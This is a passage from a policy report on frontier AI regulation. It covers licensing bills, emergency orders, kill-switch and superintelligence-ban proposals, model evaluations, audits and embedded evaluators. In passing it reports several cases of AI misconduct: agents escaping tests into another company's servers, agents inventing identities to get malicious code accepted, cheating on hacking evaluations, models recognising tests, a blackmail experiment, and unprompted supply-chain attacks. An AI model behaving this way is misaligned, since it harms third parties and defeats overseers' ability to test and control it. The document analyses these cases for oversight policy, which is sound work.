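No one can calculate such a figure for a language model. A drug trial compares patients who took the drug with patients who did not, but no agreed test shows that a model will not try to escape the next time it is tested. If regulators demanded proof of safety, they would in effect ban every new frontier model, while accepting a weak test would give the public false confidence. Supporters of licensing can answer that a licence could depend on precautions an inspector can check, such as whether the developer protects the weights and monitors its agents, rather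 than on certifying the model itself. OpenAI would have failed that kind of inspection in July 2026, because its monitors were not running on the tests that went wrong.

When a test is unreliable, the models a government can stop also depend on who bears the burden of proof. Suppose that 10 of 1,000 models are dangerous, and that a test flags 9 of them along with 5% of the 990 safe ones, about 50. Only 9 of the 59 flagged models, or 15%, are dangerous. A licensing authority could hold back all 59 for further checks. But if the government had to show that a model was more likely than not to be dangerous, and the test was its only evidence, it could not stop any of them.

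Delay is a serious problem when the technology moves this fast. If a model waited ten months for review, as a drug does, the largest training run would grow about 3.6-fold in that time at Epoch AI's median growth rate, and the model might be well behind the frontier when it came out. A deadline would help, with automatic approval if the agency missed it, as in the 30-day rule for drug trials, but an understaffed agency would then approve models it had not examined.

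Critics also expect licensing to entrench large firms. The cost of applying is the weaker part of this argument. A training run of 10²⁶ FLOP costs about $140 million if a chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second and rents for $2 an hour, and anyone who can pay that can pay for an application. Discretion is a bigger concern, because an official who can refuse a licence can favour some companies over others. Developers who publish their models' weights might never qualify if the licence required them to monitor use after release.

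A licence for release would not address accidents during development, such as the attack on Hugging Face. Governments could also require a licence before training, much as the US nuclear regulator has traditionally issued one permit to build a reactor and a separate licence to run it. But an agency that licenses training has no model to test, so it must judge the developer's competence and plans. An intermediate option would be to require permission at fixed points during development, for instance before agents get internet access.

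The bill in Congress closest to licensing is the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which would make developers submit models for government testing before selling them. According to Legisletter's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025), the bill was introduced on 29 September 2025 and would set a minimum fine of $1 million for each day of a violation.

The Senate draft, as Reuters described it, is milder. It would let the government block the release of certain models it judged unsafe, and the company could challenge the decision in federal court. According to Stan, negotiators John Thune and Ted Cruz, both Republicans, and Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat, had not settled how much power the government would hold, and the main dispute was over who would run the safety tests.

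### Emergency orders under the FRONTIER Act

The FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), a bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict the development, release or internal use of a frontier model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". This power could therefore apply to a research model that the developer never meant to sell. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) records that the bill was introduced on 23 July and referred to two committees. Crowell & Moring date it to June, when the sponsors published a discussion draft.

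"Imminent" means present or impending. The bill defines catastrophic risk much as California's SB 53 does, with the same thresholds of either 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. The risk must also be foreseeable and material.

The duty to report incidents is much broader. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a commentary on the bill, points out that developers would have to report a loss of control even if it caused no deaths or damage, although the government could act only against large risks. Under this bill, OpenAI would almost certainly have had to report the July attack. To issue an emergency order against OpenAI, the Secretary would have had to argue that agents inside Hugging Face's servers posed a material risk of a billion-dollar loss or mass casualties.

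The Secretary can issue a provisional order based on a preliminary determination, then a final order with written findings. The developer can demand a hearing, at which the Secretary must show that "adequate evidence" supports the order. The bill does not define this phrase, but federal procurement rules use it as the standard for suspending contractors. There it means enough information to support a reasonable belief, which is a lower standard than "more likely than not". If courts read the phrase the same way here, the Secretary could act on fairly early warnings.

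In a hypothetical case, a developer in the bill's highest size tier is testing an unreleased model, and everyone takes all the time the bill allows.

| Day | What happens | Time limit in the bill |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Staff discover that agents have entered a power company's control network | |
| 1 | The developer tells the police, because lives are in danger | 24 hours after discovery |
| 3 | The developer reports the incident to the Commerce Department | 72 hours after it has good reason to believe the incident occurred |
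| 4 | The licensed organisation that assesses the developer concludes that a catastrophe may be imminent | |
| 7 | That organisation refers the case to the Secretary | 72 hours after its conclusion |
| 8 | The Secretary serves a provisional order without warning, and it takes effect at once | |
| 18 | The developer asks for a hearing | 10 days after service |
| 48 | The Secretary upholds the order | 30 days after the request |
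| 50 | The Secretary issues a final order, and the developer sues in the federal district court in Washington | The provisional order would have lapsed on day 53 |
| 60 | The court sets a schedule for the case | 10 days after the suit |
| 140 | The final order lapses unless the Secretary renews it on new findings | 90 days after issue |

The agents have at least eight days in the network after staff discover them, unless the developer stops them itself. The Secretary could act on the first day, but only if somebody told him. Staff can also discover the agents late. OpenAI took almost two months to understand its own warning signs, and only developers in the highest tier would have a licensed assessor who might notice sooner. The order also cannot retrieve copies of the weights that have already left the developer's machines.

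The risk of abuse is greatest between days 8 and 50. In that period the developer can raise constitutional objections in court, but it cannot ask a judge to review the evidence. The Secretary or an officer he designates conducts the hearing. If the Secretary lets the provisional order lapse without issuing a final one, no court rules on whether the evidence justified it. A hostile administration could keep a company's new model off the market for 45 days while competitors sold theirs. It could not repeat this on the same facts, and it would have to send the order and its reasons to congressional committees within three days. Letting a judge review the provisional order within a week, while it stayed in force, would remove most of the risk of abuse with little loss of safety.

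Once an order is final, the developer can appeal to the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington. The court can intervene only if the order is arbitrary, capricious, an abuse of discretion or otherwise unlawful, so it would not weigh the evidence afresh. A developer that ignores an order faces a penalty of up to $10 million a day, about 7% of the daily revenue of a company that earns $50 billion a year. A wilful violation can also carry a ten-year prison sentence, which would probably concern the company's executives more.

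### Compulsory shutdown

The *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), H.R. 9917 in the House, would require developers to prepare for a shutdown by making sure they can stop a model from running, cut off all its users or suspend particular accounts. Democrat Ted Lieu and Republican Nathaniel Moran introduced the bill on 23 July, the same day as the FRONTIER Act. Politico's *House AI ‘kill switch’ bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms* (2026) noted that this was days after OpenAI disclosed its agents' role in the attack. But the bill's text is dated 13 July, a week before OpenAI linked its agents to the attack, so the sponsors were already working on it by then.

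The bill covers companies that offer AI to others and earn at least $500 million a year from it, and systems whose training computation would cost more than $100 million at cloud prices. On the assumptions used above, $100 million buys about 7 × 10²⁵ FLOP. The Department of Homeland Security would revise both definitions every year.

Under Reps. Lieu and Moran's bill, the Secretary of Homeland Security, acting through the federal cybersecurity agency, could order a shutdown or a milder step after consulting the Commerce Secretary and the Director of National Intelligence. The Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026) describes this as a power over systems that "can cause catastrophic harm". The bill is narrower, because the Secretary must first determine that a "covered incident" has occurred, though the bill sets no standard of proof. Covered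 incidents include unintended conduct that kills at least ten people or does $100 million in economic damage. They also include a loss of control, sabotage of a shutdown instruction, or a model hiding a capability from its monitors, even if nobody is harmed.

The government could therefore shut down a deceptive model before it hurt anyone. But if a new test showed that a well-behaved model could guide an amateur through making a pathogen, the Secretary would have to wait for an incident. The FRONTIER Act covers that case if the danger is imminent, so the two bills would work better together.

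The Kill Switch Act also excludes anything that happens in "red-teaming or other structured testing". OpenAI could have argued that this exception covered the July attack, since it began in a structured test. The bill defines red-teaming as testing in a controlled environment, so the government could have replied that the agents left that environment when they entered another company's servers. But the bill doesn't define "other structured testing", so the outcome is hard to predict. Limiting the exception to conduct that stays inside the test environment would fix this.

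A developer has 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider, and the shutdown stays in force in the meantime. If the Secretary does not answer within five days, the request fails automatically. The developer can also take the case to the D.C. Circuit within 60 days of the order, far sooner than it could go to court under the FRONTIER Act. Roll Call's *AI companies would need kill switch under new bipartisan bill* (2026) puts the maximum fine for defying a shutdown order at $20 million a day.

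Switching off a widely used model can itself cause harm if hospitals or banks depend on it. The bill requires the department to consider that danger and the option of moving users to a backup or an earlier model. A company that receives an order must preserve the weights and activity records. Investigators need them, but keeping the weights also means that someone could steal them or restart the model. A kill switch works only on machines that the company controls, so it would not stop a model whose weights had been published or one that had copied itself elsewhere.

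### A ban on superintelligence

Sanders and Casar set out the scope of their bill in a one-page summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*. A company that broke the ban would face a "corporate death penalty", presumably forced dissolution. They announced the bill on 3 September and introduced it on 23 September, so accounts from early September that say it has no bill number were correct at the time.

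The definition covers any AI system that matches or exceeds human cognitive abilities "across a broad range of domains or tasks", or that someone could easily modify to do so. This threshold is much lower than the usual one for superintelligence, which requires a system to be far more capable than any human. The summary does not specify whether the comparison is with an average person or an expert. A model that wins gold medals in mathematics, writes software and answers medical questions might already qualify, so a strict regulator could ban products now on sale.

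A system also counts if it could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity, for example by overthrowing the US government. This criterion is closer to the existential danger, but nobody can test it directly. Crowell & Moring describe the definition differently, listing criteria that include the ability to accelerate AI research, break into secured systems and keep running when a human tries to shut the system down. Evaluators could test for these abilities, and OpenAI's agents have already shown that they can break into secured systems. A court would need to know whether a system must have all of these abilities or only one.

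According to the bill's summary, a new cabinet-level agency would monitor frontier systems throughout their life, supervise the removal of dangerous abilities and oversee the destruction of any superintelligence. The agency would have to judge in advance whether a training run might produce something illegal, because by the time a finished model could be tested, the offence would already have happened. The bill's pause on advanced development avoids this problem for a while. The pause would end once the agency had rules and a review process for models, and developers of lesser models would then probably face something like licensing.

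Andrea Miotti, who heads the campaign group ControlAI, argues in Persuasion for a ban on AI systems vastly smarter than people. He says pre-release tests are not enough because nobody knows how to keep control of such systems and developers barely understand the models they already have. Even if one company solved the control problem, he adds, it could not stop another from going ahead without a ban. His argument is strong if such systems are close and alignment is as hard as he believes. If not, a ban would give up large benefits to prevent a danger that ordinary precautions might have handled.

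| Proposal | Who decides | What the government must show | How the developer can appeal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Senate draft | Still under negotiation | That the model is unsafe | In federal court |
| FRONTIER Act | Secretary of Commerce | An imminent catastrophic risk, on adequate evidence | Hearing within the department, then the district court after a final order |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Secretary of Homeland Security | That a covered incident has occurred | Petition to the Secretary, and review by the D.C. Circuit |
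| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | A new cabinet-level agency | That the system meets the definition | None mentioned in the sponsors' summary |

### The withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos

The government has already stopped two frontier models without any of these bills. In April 2026, Anthropic withheld its Mythos model from wide release because it could carry out cyberattacks, then offered the public a scaled-back version called Fable 5. According to Miotti in Persuasion, the Trump administration used export controls in June to bar foreign nationals from using the models, and Anthropic had to disable both.

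Export controls are meant to keep sensitive goods and technology from foreign rivals. American rules can treat giving a foreigner access to controlled technology as an export, even inside the United States. Anthropic would have needed to know the nationality of everyone who used the models, which may be why Americans also lost access under a rule about foreigners.

The episode shows that officials can act fast, but the procedure was poor because export control law does not require a public finding that a model is dangerous, and Congress has exempted most decisions under that law from the usual court review of government agencies. Export controls also fit the risk badly, because they would not have applied to a model that only Americans used, even though such a model could escape its developer's control just as easily.

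The FRONTIER Act is meant to prevent a repetition. Its emergency order would be the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a frontier model on the ground of imminent catastrophic risk. A developer could sue over any other measure taken substantially for that reason. But officials could avoid this limit by giving a different reason, such as espionage. The limit would also reduce safety if the Commerce Secretary refused to act in a real emergency, because nobody else in the government could use another power to restrict the model on that ground.

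### Preemption of state laws

On 1 July 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill. That December, President Trump signed Executive Order 14365. According to Broadband Breakfast, under the order a Justice Department task force was to fight state AI laws, and states with "onerous" rules became ineligible for part of a federal broadband fund. A president cannot repeal state laws by executive order, so the task force would have to persuade courts to strike them down. In March 2026, the White House asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard".

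Obernolte and Trahan's discussion draft followed in June. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) quotes Brad Carson of Americans for Responsible Innovation, who objected that the draft would turn the states' minimum protections into a federal ceiling. The FRONTIER Act as introduced in July has no three-year limit and bars states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in risk disclosure, outside audits and incident reporting. The summary from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan names the California, New York and Illinois acts as the bill's targets, which suggests that it covers existing laws despite the word "new".

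The bill would still allow ordinary negligence suits because it preserves laws that do not single out AI developers. It would probably bar states from licensing frontier models, since its ban on state audit rules also covers requirements for approval before training or release. The bill does not mention state shutdown orders, so courts would have to decide whether a state could still create the power to issue them.

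Industry's main argument is cost. The Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group, counted 1,134 state AI bills in 2025, of which 131 became law. It estimates that preemption would benefit the federal budget by about $600 billion through 2035. According to Broadband Breakfast, some $561 billion of this is extra tax revenue from faster AI adoption, based on the association's assumptions. The figure is of little use for judging the cost of frontier safety laws, because only three states have them and a company can meet most of their requirements with the same documents.

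Opponents of preemption have the better argument as long as the federal standard is weak or nonexistent. If Congress enacted real emergency powers, preemption would sacrifice less safety, because no state has such powers. Trahan's revision of 19 November largely removes the conflict, because it would make the federal rules a minimum and let states keep or pass more protective laws. That is safer if a later administration neglects enforcement, but companies would still have to follow several sets of rules.

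### What the midterms change

Lau and colleagues report that Democrats won at least 259 House seats to the Republicans' 173, and a 56–44 majority in the Senate. Thune and Cruz will lose control of the Senate's agenda when Democrats take over in January 2027. Bills that have not passed by then will lapse, so sponsors will have to reintroduce the FRONTIER Act, the Kill Switch Act and the superintelligence ban.

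The new Democratic majority can hold hearings and demand documents from developers, but it cannot pass a regulatory law alone. Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate to overcome a filibuster, so the Democrats would need at least four Republicans. If Trump vetoed a bill, an override with every member voting would take 290 votes in the House, 31 more than the Democrats have, and 67 in the Senate, 11 more than they have. The administration has shown little interest in creating new regulators. Forkast reports that two senior administration officials co-hosted the meeting that produced the G20's Carolina Principles, which advise against creating new bodies just for AI.

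Kill switches and emergency orders have the best prospects, because both bills had Republican sponsors from the start. But Obernolte had not agreed to Trahan's changes by the end of November, and Trahan may go ahead without him. The ban has less support in Congress, although it is gaining advocates. Senator-elect Abdul El-Sayed wants to prohibit recursive self-improvement as well as superintelligence. Representative Ro Khanna plans a bill to forbid models capable of recursive self-improvement until there are safeguards, with criminal penalties for employees who deploy unauthorised systems. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) concluded that Sanders sees an audience for much more aggressive policy, whatever happens to his bill.

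States may act before Congress does. Democrats gained six governorships, for a total of 30, and took full control of six more state governments. Companies that want uniform rules therefore have more reason than a year ago to accept a federal law, but the version Trahan now proposes would not make the rules uniform.

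## How regulators test models and audit developers

Officials have to find out whether a model is dangerous before they can suspend it or refuse it a licence on those grounds. Evaluators first need access to the model, and then test what it can do and how it behaves when nobody has asked it to cause harm. They can also review the developer's argument that the model is safe, audit whether the company follows its own procedures, and keep checking after release. Most of this still depends on the developer's consent.

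### Who can demand access

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) has tested frontier models since late 2023. It had over 30 technical researchers by May 2024 (AI Security Institute, 2024), and its predecessor started with £100 million of public money in 2023. Bloomberg's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency* calls it the world's best-funded government-backed AI body. But it has no legal power to make a company hand over a model (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026, *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*), and its findings are not binding, according to Raconteur's *Inside the UK's AI Security Institute*.

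Its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in the Commerce Department, also relies on agreements with developers, and it started with much less money. Congress allowed its predecessor up to $10 million in 2024. The pre-release reviews that President Trump ordered in June 2026 are also voluntary. CNA's *Anthropic resumes AI cyber evaluations after Claude hacking incidents* reported that the administration had settled the details of the cybersecurity tests by the end of August, but the framework was confidential, so outsiders could not judge how demanding the tests were.

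Only the EU AI Office can demand access and fine a company that refuses. It has not yet publicly used that power to evaluate a model. According to the Commission, the office has more than 125 staff, but only some of them supervise general-purpose models.

Independent evaluators have no legal powers. The best known is METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), the non-profit that examined the Hugging Face attack. Beth Barnes founded it in 2022 after leaving OpenAI, and it had 20 employees in 2024, according to TIME's *Nobody Knows How to Safety-Test AI*.

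Events in September 2026 showed how easily Britain can lose access to new models when that access depends on consent. Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 on 1 September without letting AISI test it first. ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* quotes AISI's director telling a parliamentary committee chair that no organisation outside the United States had the model, although AISI did test OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release. Later that month the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from AISI until American agencies had reviewed them. Access returned after 17 days, according to Cavanaugh and Camilleri. The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says* reports that a minister confirmed on 12 October that AISI was testing Google's Gemini 4 Argon. Parliament could pass a law to keep untested models off the British market,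 but it could not order an American company to defy the US government.

What evaluators can learn also depends on the kind of access they have. An evaluator who can use only the public chatbot may mistake its refusals for inability. Evaluators need a version without safeguards to measure what a model can do, and they usually need its written reasoning and some record of its training to explain why it did something.

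### A simulated attack on a company network

AISI's test "The Last Ones" simulates a cyberattack on a company. The network has about 20 machines in four segments, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*. An AI agent starts inside the network without passwords. It has to map the network, find weaknesses, steal login details, move from machine to machine and copy data from a protected database. The attack takes 32 steps, which *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) groups into nine milestones. The agent has standard security-testing software, and it condenses the record of its work when that record gets too long. AISI estimates that a human expert would need 20 hours to complete the attack.

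Each attempt can use up to 100 million tokens. The AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports the first complete attacks, by an Anthropic model, in April 2026. The institute's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* gives the May results. Onyxdigital's blog post *It was in the system card* quotes the July result from the document that Anthropic published with Claude Opus 5.

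| Model | Reported | Complete attacks | 95% confidence interval for the success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | April 2026 | 0 of 10 | 0–31% |
| Claude Mythos Preview, first version | April 2026 | 3 of 10 | 7–65% |
| GPT-5.5 | May 2026 | 3 of 10 | 7–65% |
| Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | May 2026 | 6 of 10 | 26–88% |
| Claude Opus 5 | July 2026 | 8 of 10 | 44–97% |

The intervals treat the attempts as independent. GPT-5.5's first published score was 2 of 10. Partial progress varied among the models that fell short. The first version of Mythos Preview averaged 22 steps across all its attempts, and Opus 4.6 averaged 16. Ten attempts are too few to separate models with similar scores, and AISI judged Opus 5 and Mythos Preview about equally capable. But a rise from none to eight within months is very unlikely to be luck.

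AISI concluded from the April result that Mythos Preview could at least attack small, weakly defended company networks once it had access to them. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) calls this kind of finding a lower bound, because the model can do at least this much and may be able to do more. A lower bound is enough to justify some precautions, so a regulator could require the developer to guard the weights more closely, screen customers, or cut its own agents off from the internet.

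The result does not show whether the model could break into a bank or a power company, because the simulated network has no defenders and an agent is not penalized for setting off alarms. AISI had also told the model to attack, so the test does not show whether it would do so unprompted. The test also does not measure the safeguards on the public version, which need separate tests. Raconteur reports that in earlier tests of 22 models, AISI found ways around the safeguards of every one.

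### What a failed test leaves open

AISI's second simulation, "Cooling Tower", involves industrial control systems. The first version of Mythos Preview never completed it. It got stuck in the ordinary office computers on the way, so its failure showed little about its skill with industrial equipment. By May, only weeks later, the newer version of the same model had completed the simulation in 3 of 10 attempts, so a regulator would have been wrong to treat the first result as proof of inability.

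A test can also miss an ability by chance. A model that succeeds in 3% of attempts has a 74% chance of failing ten times in a row (0.97¹⁰ ≈ 0.74), but an attacker who makes 100 attempts has a 95% chance of at least one success. The second number matters more when a single success is enough to cause the harm, and regulators rarely have the money to run that many attempts.

Money also limits the tests. AISI found that scores on its simulations were still rising at 100 million tokens. In July it warned that developers and policymakers who rely on cheaper tests may underestimate a model, according to MLex's *AI cyber risks may be understated by lower-budget tests, UK institute warns* (2026). A criminal group or a foreign state may spend more on one attack than an institute spends on testing a model.

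Tests also become less useful as models improve, because once models reach the top of a test, regulators can no longer use it to compare how dangerous they are. AISI tracks progress with a set of shorter hacking tasks, and it caps each attempt at 2.5 million tokens so that it can compare old and new models. Even under this cap, Mythos Preview solved all six of the longest tasks, which take human experts eight hours or more, on every attempt. Without the cap, success rates are so high that AISI cannot calculate a trend. AISI is now building harder simulations with active defences.

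A high score can also mislead. In July 2026 the AI Security Institute (AISI) reported cheating in all of its evaluations of hacking ability (*Updates on AISI's work*). An agent that finds the answer key has shown some skill, but not necessarily the one the evaluator wanted to measure, so someone has to read what the agents did as well as count the passes.

### Testing how a model behaves

In a behavioural test, evaluators give a model a task and a chance to misbehave, then count how often it does. In September 2026 AISI reported that GPT-6 Astra was more likely than earlier OpenAI models to carry out supply-chain attacks in simulations without being asked. Such an attack plants malicious code in software that other people install. The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026) gives the rate as 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol,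 with OpenAI's cyber safeguards switched off.

Researchers at AISI had themselves criticised much of this work a year earlier. According to Transformer's *Are AI scheming evaluations broken?*, they complained that many tests for scheming, in which a model secretly works against its developers, relied on anecdotes and lacked control conditions. They compared the field to the 1970s research that mistook chimpanzees' gestures for language. In one well-known example, Anthropic researchers got a model to blackmail a fictional employee by closing off its other options one after another. Aengus Lynch, who led that work, answered that a deliberately shocking demonstration educates people about the risk.

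Both sides have a point, but the blackmail experiment is of limited use to a regulator because it shows only that the behaviour is possible. The comparison of Astra with Sol is more useful because a large increase under the same conditions is a good reason to ask the developer what changed in training, even though the result doesn't mean Astra would attack real software in 29% of its tasks.

Testing relies on models behaving the same way when they are not being tested. Researchers have found that recent models can often recognise a test, and a model that does may behave better than it would in ordinary use. Hiding the test is difficult. In April AISI put an agent in an isolated environment on its research platform and took steps to conceal where the agent was running. The agent still named AISI, identified one of its operators and reconstructed a timeline of some of the institute's research.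 Evaluators can respond by studying records of real use or the model's internal workings, but both require much deeper access.

Testing can also do harm. In an AISI cyber evaluation with internet access, agents took 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations between 25 and 28 July. Onyxdigital reports that Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them across 122 runs, and Out-Law's *UK security body confirms ‘unprompted’ cyber attacks by AI agents* identifies the other model as GPT-5.6 Sol. One agent invented several identities to persuade the maintainer of an open-source project to accept malicious code. The attempt failed, and AISI said it knew of no real harm.

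Onyxdigital points out that on 24 July, a day before these runs began, AISI published its judgement that Mythos 5 could attack weakly secured networks. The institute had measured the danger correctly but had not changed how it ran its own tests. It then paused its riskiest cyber evaluations. The AI Security Institute's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) lists live monitoring, tighter limits on internet access and a review of how the institute designs its tests. By 1 October it could resume most of the work. The OpenAI and Anthropic incidents of the summer also began in tests, so any law that requires testing should set security standards for the testers as well.

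### The developer's safety case

No set of tests covers every way a model could cause a catastrophe, so a regulator can ask the developer for a safety case. AISI defines this as a structured argument that a system is safe in a particular training or deployment context. The developer divides its main claim into smaller claims and gives evidence for each, and the reviewer looks for the weakest claim.

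Apollo Research, a non-profit that studies scheming, is assessing a set of safety claims at OpenAI, according to *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, a post by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz. The claims address the concern that OpenAI's models might covertly work against the company. They are that training did not reward subversion, that strong tests do not bring it out, that models have not attempted it in internal use, and that monitors could detect the reasoning behind it. If models can hide their reasoning, the fourth claim fails and the third becomes much weaker, because OpenAI would no longer know whether it had missed any attempts.

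Safety cases get harder to make as models improve. The simplest argument is that a model lacks the ability to do serious damage, and AISI published a template for it in 2024. After the results on "The Last Ones", developers of the best models can no longer use that argument for attacks on weakly defended networks. They have to argue that safeguards would prevent such attacks or that the model would not attempt them, and both are harder to prove.

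British regulators have required safety cases from offshore oil operators since the Piper Alpha fire killed 167 people in 1988. But in 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod with a recently completed safety case caught fire over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review (2009) found that the people who wrote the safety case had assumed the aircraft was safe, and that the independent adviser had approved their work without examining it properly. An AI developer that has already fixed its launch date will be tempted to make the same assumption about its model.

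### Choosing the auditor

An audit examines the developer more than the model. Auditors might check who can copy the model's weights, whether staff act on alerts, and whether the developer follows its safety framework. Auditors may report their findings more or less frankly depending partly on who hired them.

| Design | Who chooses the auditor | Who pays | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company's own auditor, as in the White House Accord | The developer | The developer | Bad news can cost the auditor its client |
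| Registered auditor | The developer, from an official list | Usually the developer | Developers can shop for leniency |
| Government inspector | The state | The state, or industry through fees | Political pressure and lack of expertise |
| Embedded evaluator | The developer | The developer or the evaluator's donors | The developer can narrow the access |

Financial auditing shows what can happen under the first design. Arthur Andersen audited the energy company Enron, which collapsed in 2001 after years of hiding debts. In 2000, Andersen earned $25 million from Enron for the audit and $27 million for other services, so a dispute over the accounts would have put both fees at risk. Congress responded in 2002 by barring auditors from selling many other services to the companies they audit and creating a board to inspect the auditors.

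In the Indian state of Gujarat, where polluting factories had to hire private auditors, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues ran an experiment that changed the system for a random group of factories (*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, 2013). They assigned the auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and rechecked some of their measurements. Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of factories broke the limit for particulates, when the true share was 59%. Auditors in the new system were 80% less likely to pass a factory falsely, and the factories polluted less. AI auditors have no instrument as reliable as a particulate meter, so their work would be harder to recheck. But random assignment and central payment would be easy to copy, and neither the Accord nor Illinois's audit law includes them.

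A California bill, AB 1405, as drafted in 2025, would make AI auditors register with a state agency, limit their conflicts of interest and let the public report misconduct. SB 813, as introduced the same year, would go further by having the attorney general approve private bodies to certify developers. Certified developers would gain a defence against some lawsuits over injuries. That gives companies a strong reason to take part, but also a reason to choose the most lenient certifier, much as banks before 2008 could take their mortgage securities to whichever rating agency was most generous. The state would have to withdraw approval from lax certifiers, which takes nearly as much expertise as inspecting developers directly.

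Government inspectors do not need to win clients, but they can still be swayed by the interests of the companies they inspect. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission stations its own staff at every working nuclear power plant. Yet in 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found that leaking acid had eaten through almost all of the steel in one spot of the reactor's lid. The commission had let the owner postpone an inspection by about six weeks, and its inspector general later concluded that it had done so largely to spare the company the cost.

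### Embedded evaluators at Anthropic and OpenAI

Dario Amodei promised on 12 September 2026 to give outside evaluators about the same access to Anthropic as employees have, and Sam Altman promised the same for OpenAI. Anthropic's first choice was Faculty, the AI business of the consulting firm Accenture. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic will pay for this work directly and that Anthropic and Accenture already run a joint business group. A group of evaluators objected in an open letter, arguing that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the laboratory they assess. Enron's collapse showed the risk of such conflicts, because its auditor also sold it consulting services.

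The next dispute was about publication. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* cited two people familiar with the talks who said both companies were still seeking strict editorial control on 5 October. Anthropic called this an inaccurate account of its discussions as a whole, and OpenAI denied wanting approval over full reports. Companies have reason to worry about trade secrets, since an evaluator may later work at a rival. But details of how a company trained a model may be both its most valuable secret and the best evidence of risk.

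Anthropic's agreement with METR, announced on 15 October, comes close to what Amodei promised. Six METR employees have desks, company equipment and nearly the same internal tools as Anthropic's risk staff, according to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*. They cannot see customer data or legally privileged conversations, and they generally cannot see the models' architecture. Anthropic can redact narrow categories of information but cannot veto METR's conclusions, and METR can say publicly if it thinks the redactions are excessive.

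OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo, METR, Transluce and Goodfire on 16 November. The agreements are limited in scope, although the evaluators get unreleased models, source code and training data where their work requires it. Apollo will have six people at the company for four months. METR will study misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run, a narrower project than it had proposed. Transluce has six weeks and cannot publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. Mowshowitz welcomes the work but notes that the evaluators cannot read the company's internal messages and may speak only to certain staff. None of the four will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments, which is the main purpose of an audit.

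Formal access is also less useful if employees are afraid to talk. In October OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, saying that they had broken its rules on sensitive information. According to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026), two of them believe they were dismissed because of how they communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputes their account. Whoever is right, remaining staff will probably hesitate before telling an evaluator something awkward.

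Anthropic compares its evaluators to the examiners whom regulators place inside large banks, though it admits the parallel is imperfect. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs objects that banks get whole teams of examiners and that six people cannot audit a frontier laboratory. A more serious difference is that a bank examiner works for an authority that can restrict the bank's business, whereas METR can only publish. Even examiners backed by such an authority can achieve too little. When Silicon Valley Bank failed in 2023, it had 31 open warnings from its supervisors, who had seen many of the problems but had not forced the bank to fix them.

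### Checks after release

A test result applies to one version of a model with particular tools. A newer version of Mythos Preview, released under the same name, did twice as well on "The Last Ones" as the version AISI had tested weeks before. Regulators would miss such a change if the rules required only one test before launch. They could require a new test whenever a developer substantially retrains a model or connects it to more powerful tools, and use incident reports to decide what to test next.

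On 12 October the British government said that it would amend its Cyber Security and Resilience Bill to cover loss of control, including the reporting of serious AI incidents and near misses, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans*. California's law does not cover near misses. The British government has not yet decided which organisations would have to report. If the duty covered only hospitals and power companies, AI developers would not have to report an agent that escaped during their own tests.

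## What kind of international institution to build

When the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic in September 2026 to keep new models from Britain's AI Security Institute, Britain had no international body to turn to, because nobody has created one with powers over frontier AI. Anyone who wants to create one must first decide what it should do. Governments already have institutions that do the seven most likely tasks in other fields.

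| Task | Usual model | What it does | What made it possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scientific assessment | Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), 1988 | Summarises research for governments | Governments approve the summaries but need not act on them |
| Common standards | International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), under a 1944 treaty | Writes minimum rules for aircraft, crews and airports | Airlines need permission to land abroad |
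| Certification of countries | Financial Action Task Force (FATF), 1989 | Lists countries that do too little against money laundering | Banks everywhere need the large financial centres |
| Inspection | International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), 1957 | Checks that states do not divert nuclear material to weapons | Material for bombs is scarce and hard to make |
| Emergency coordination | Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident, 1986 | Obliges states to warn others of radiation that may cross borders | The Chernobyl accident |
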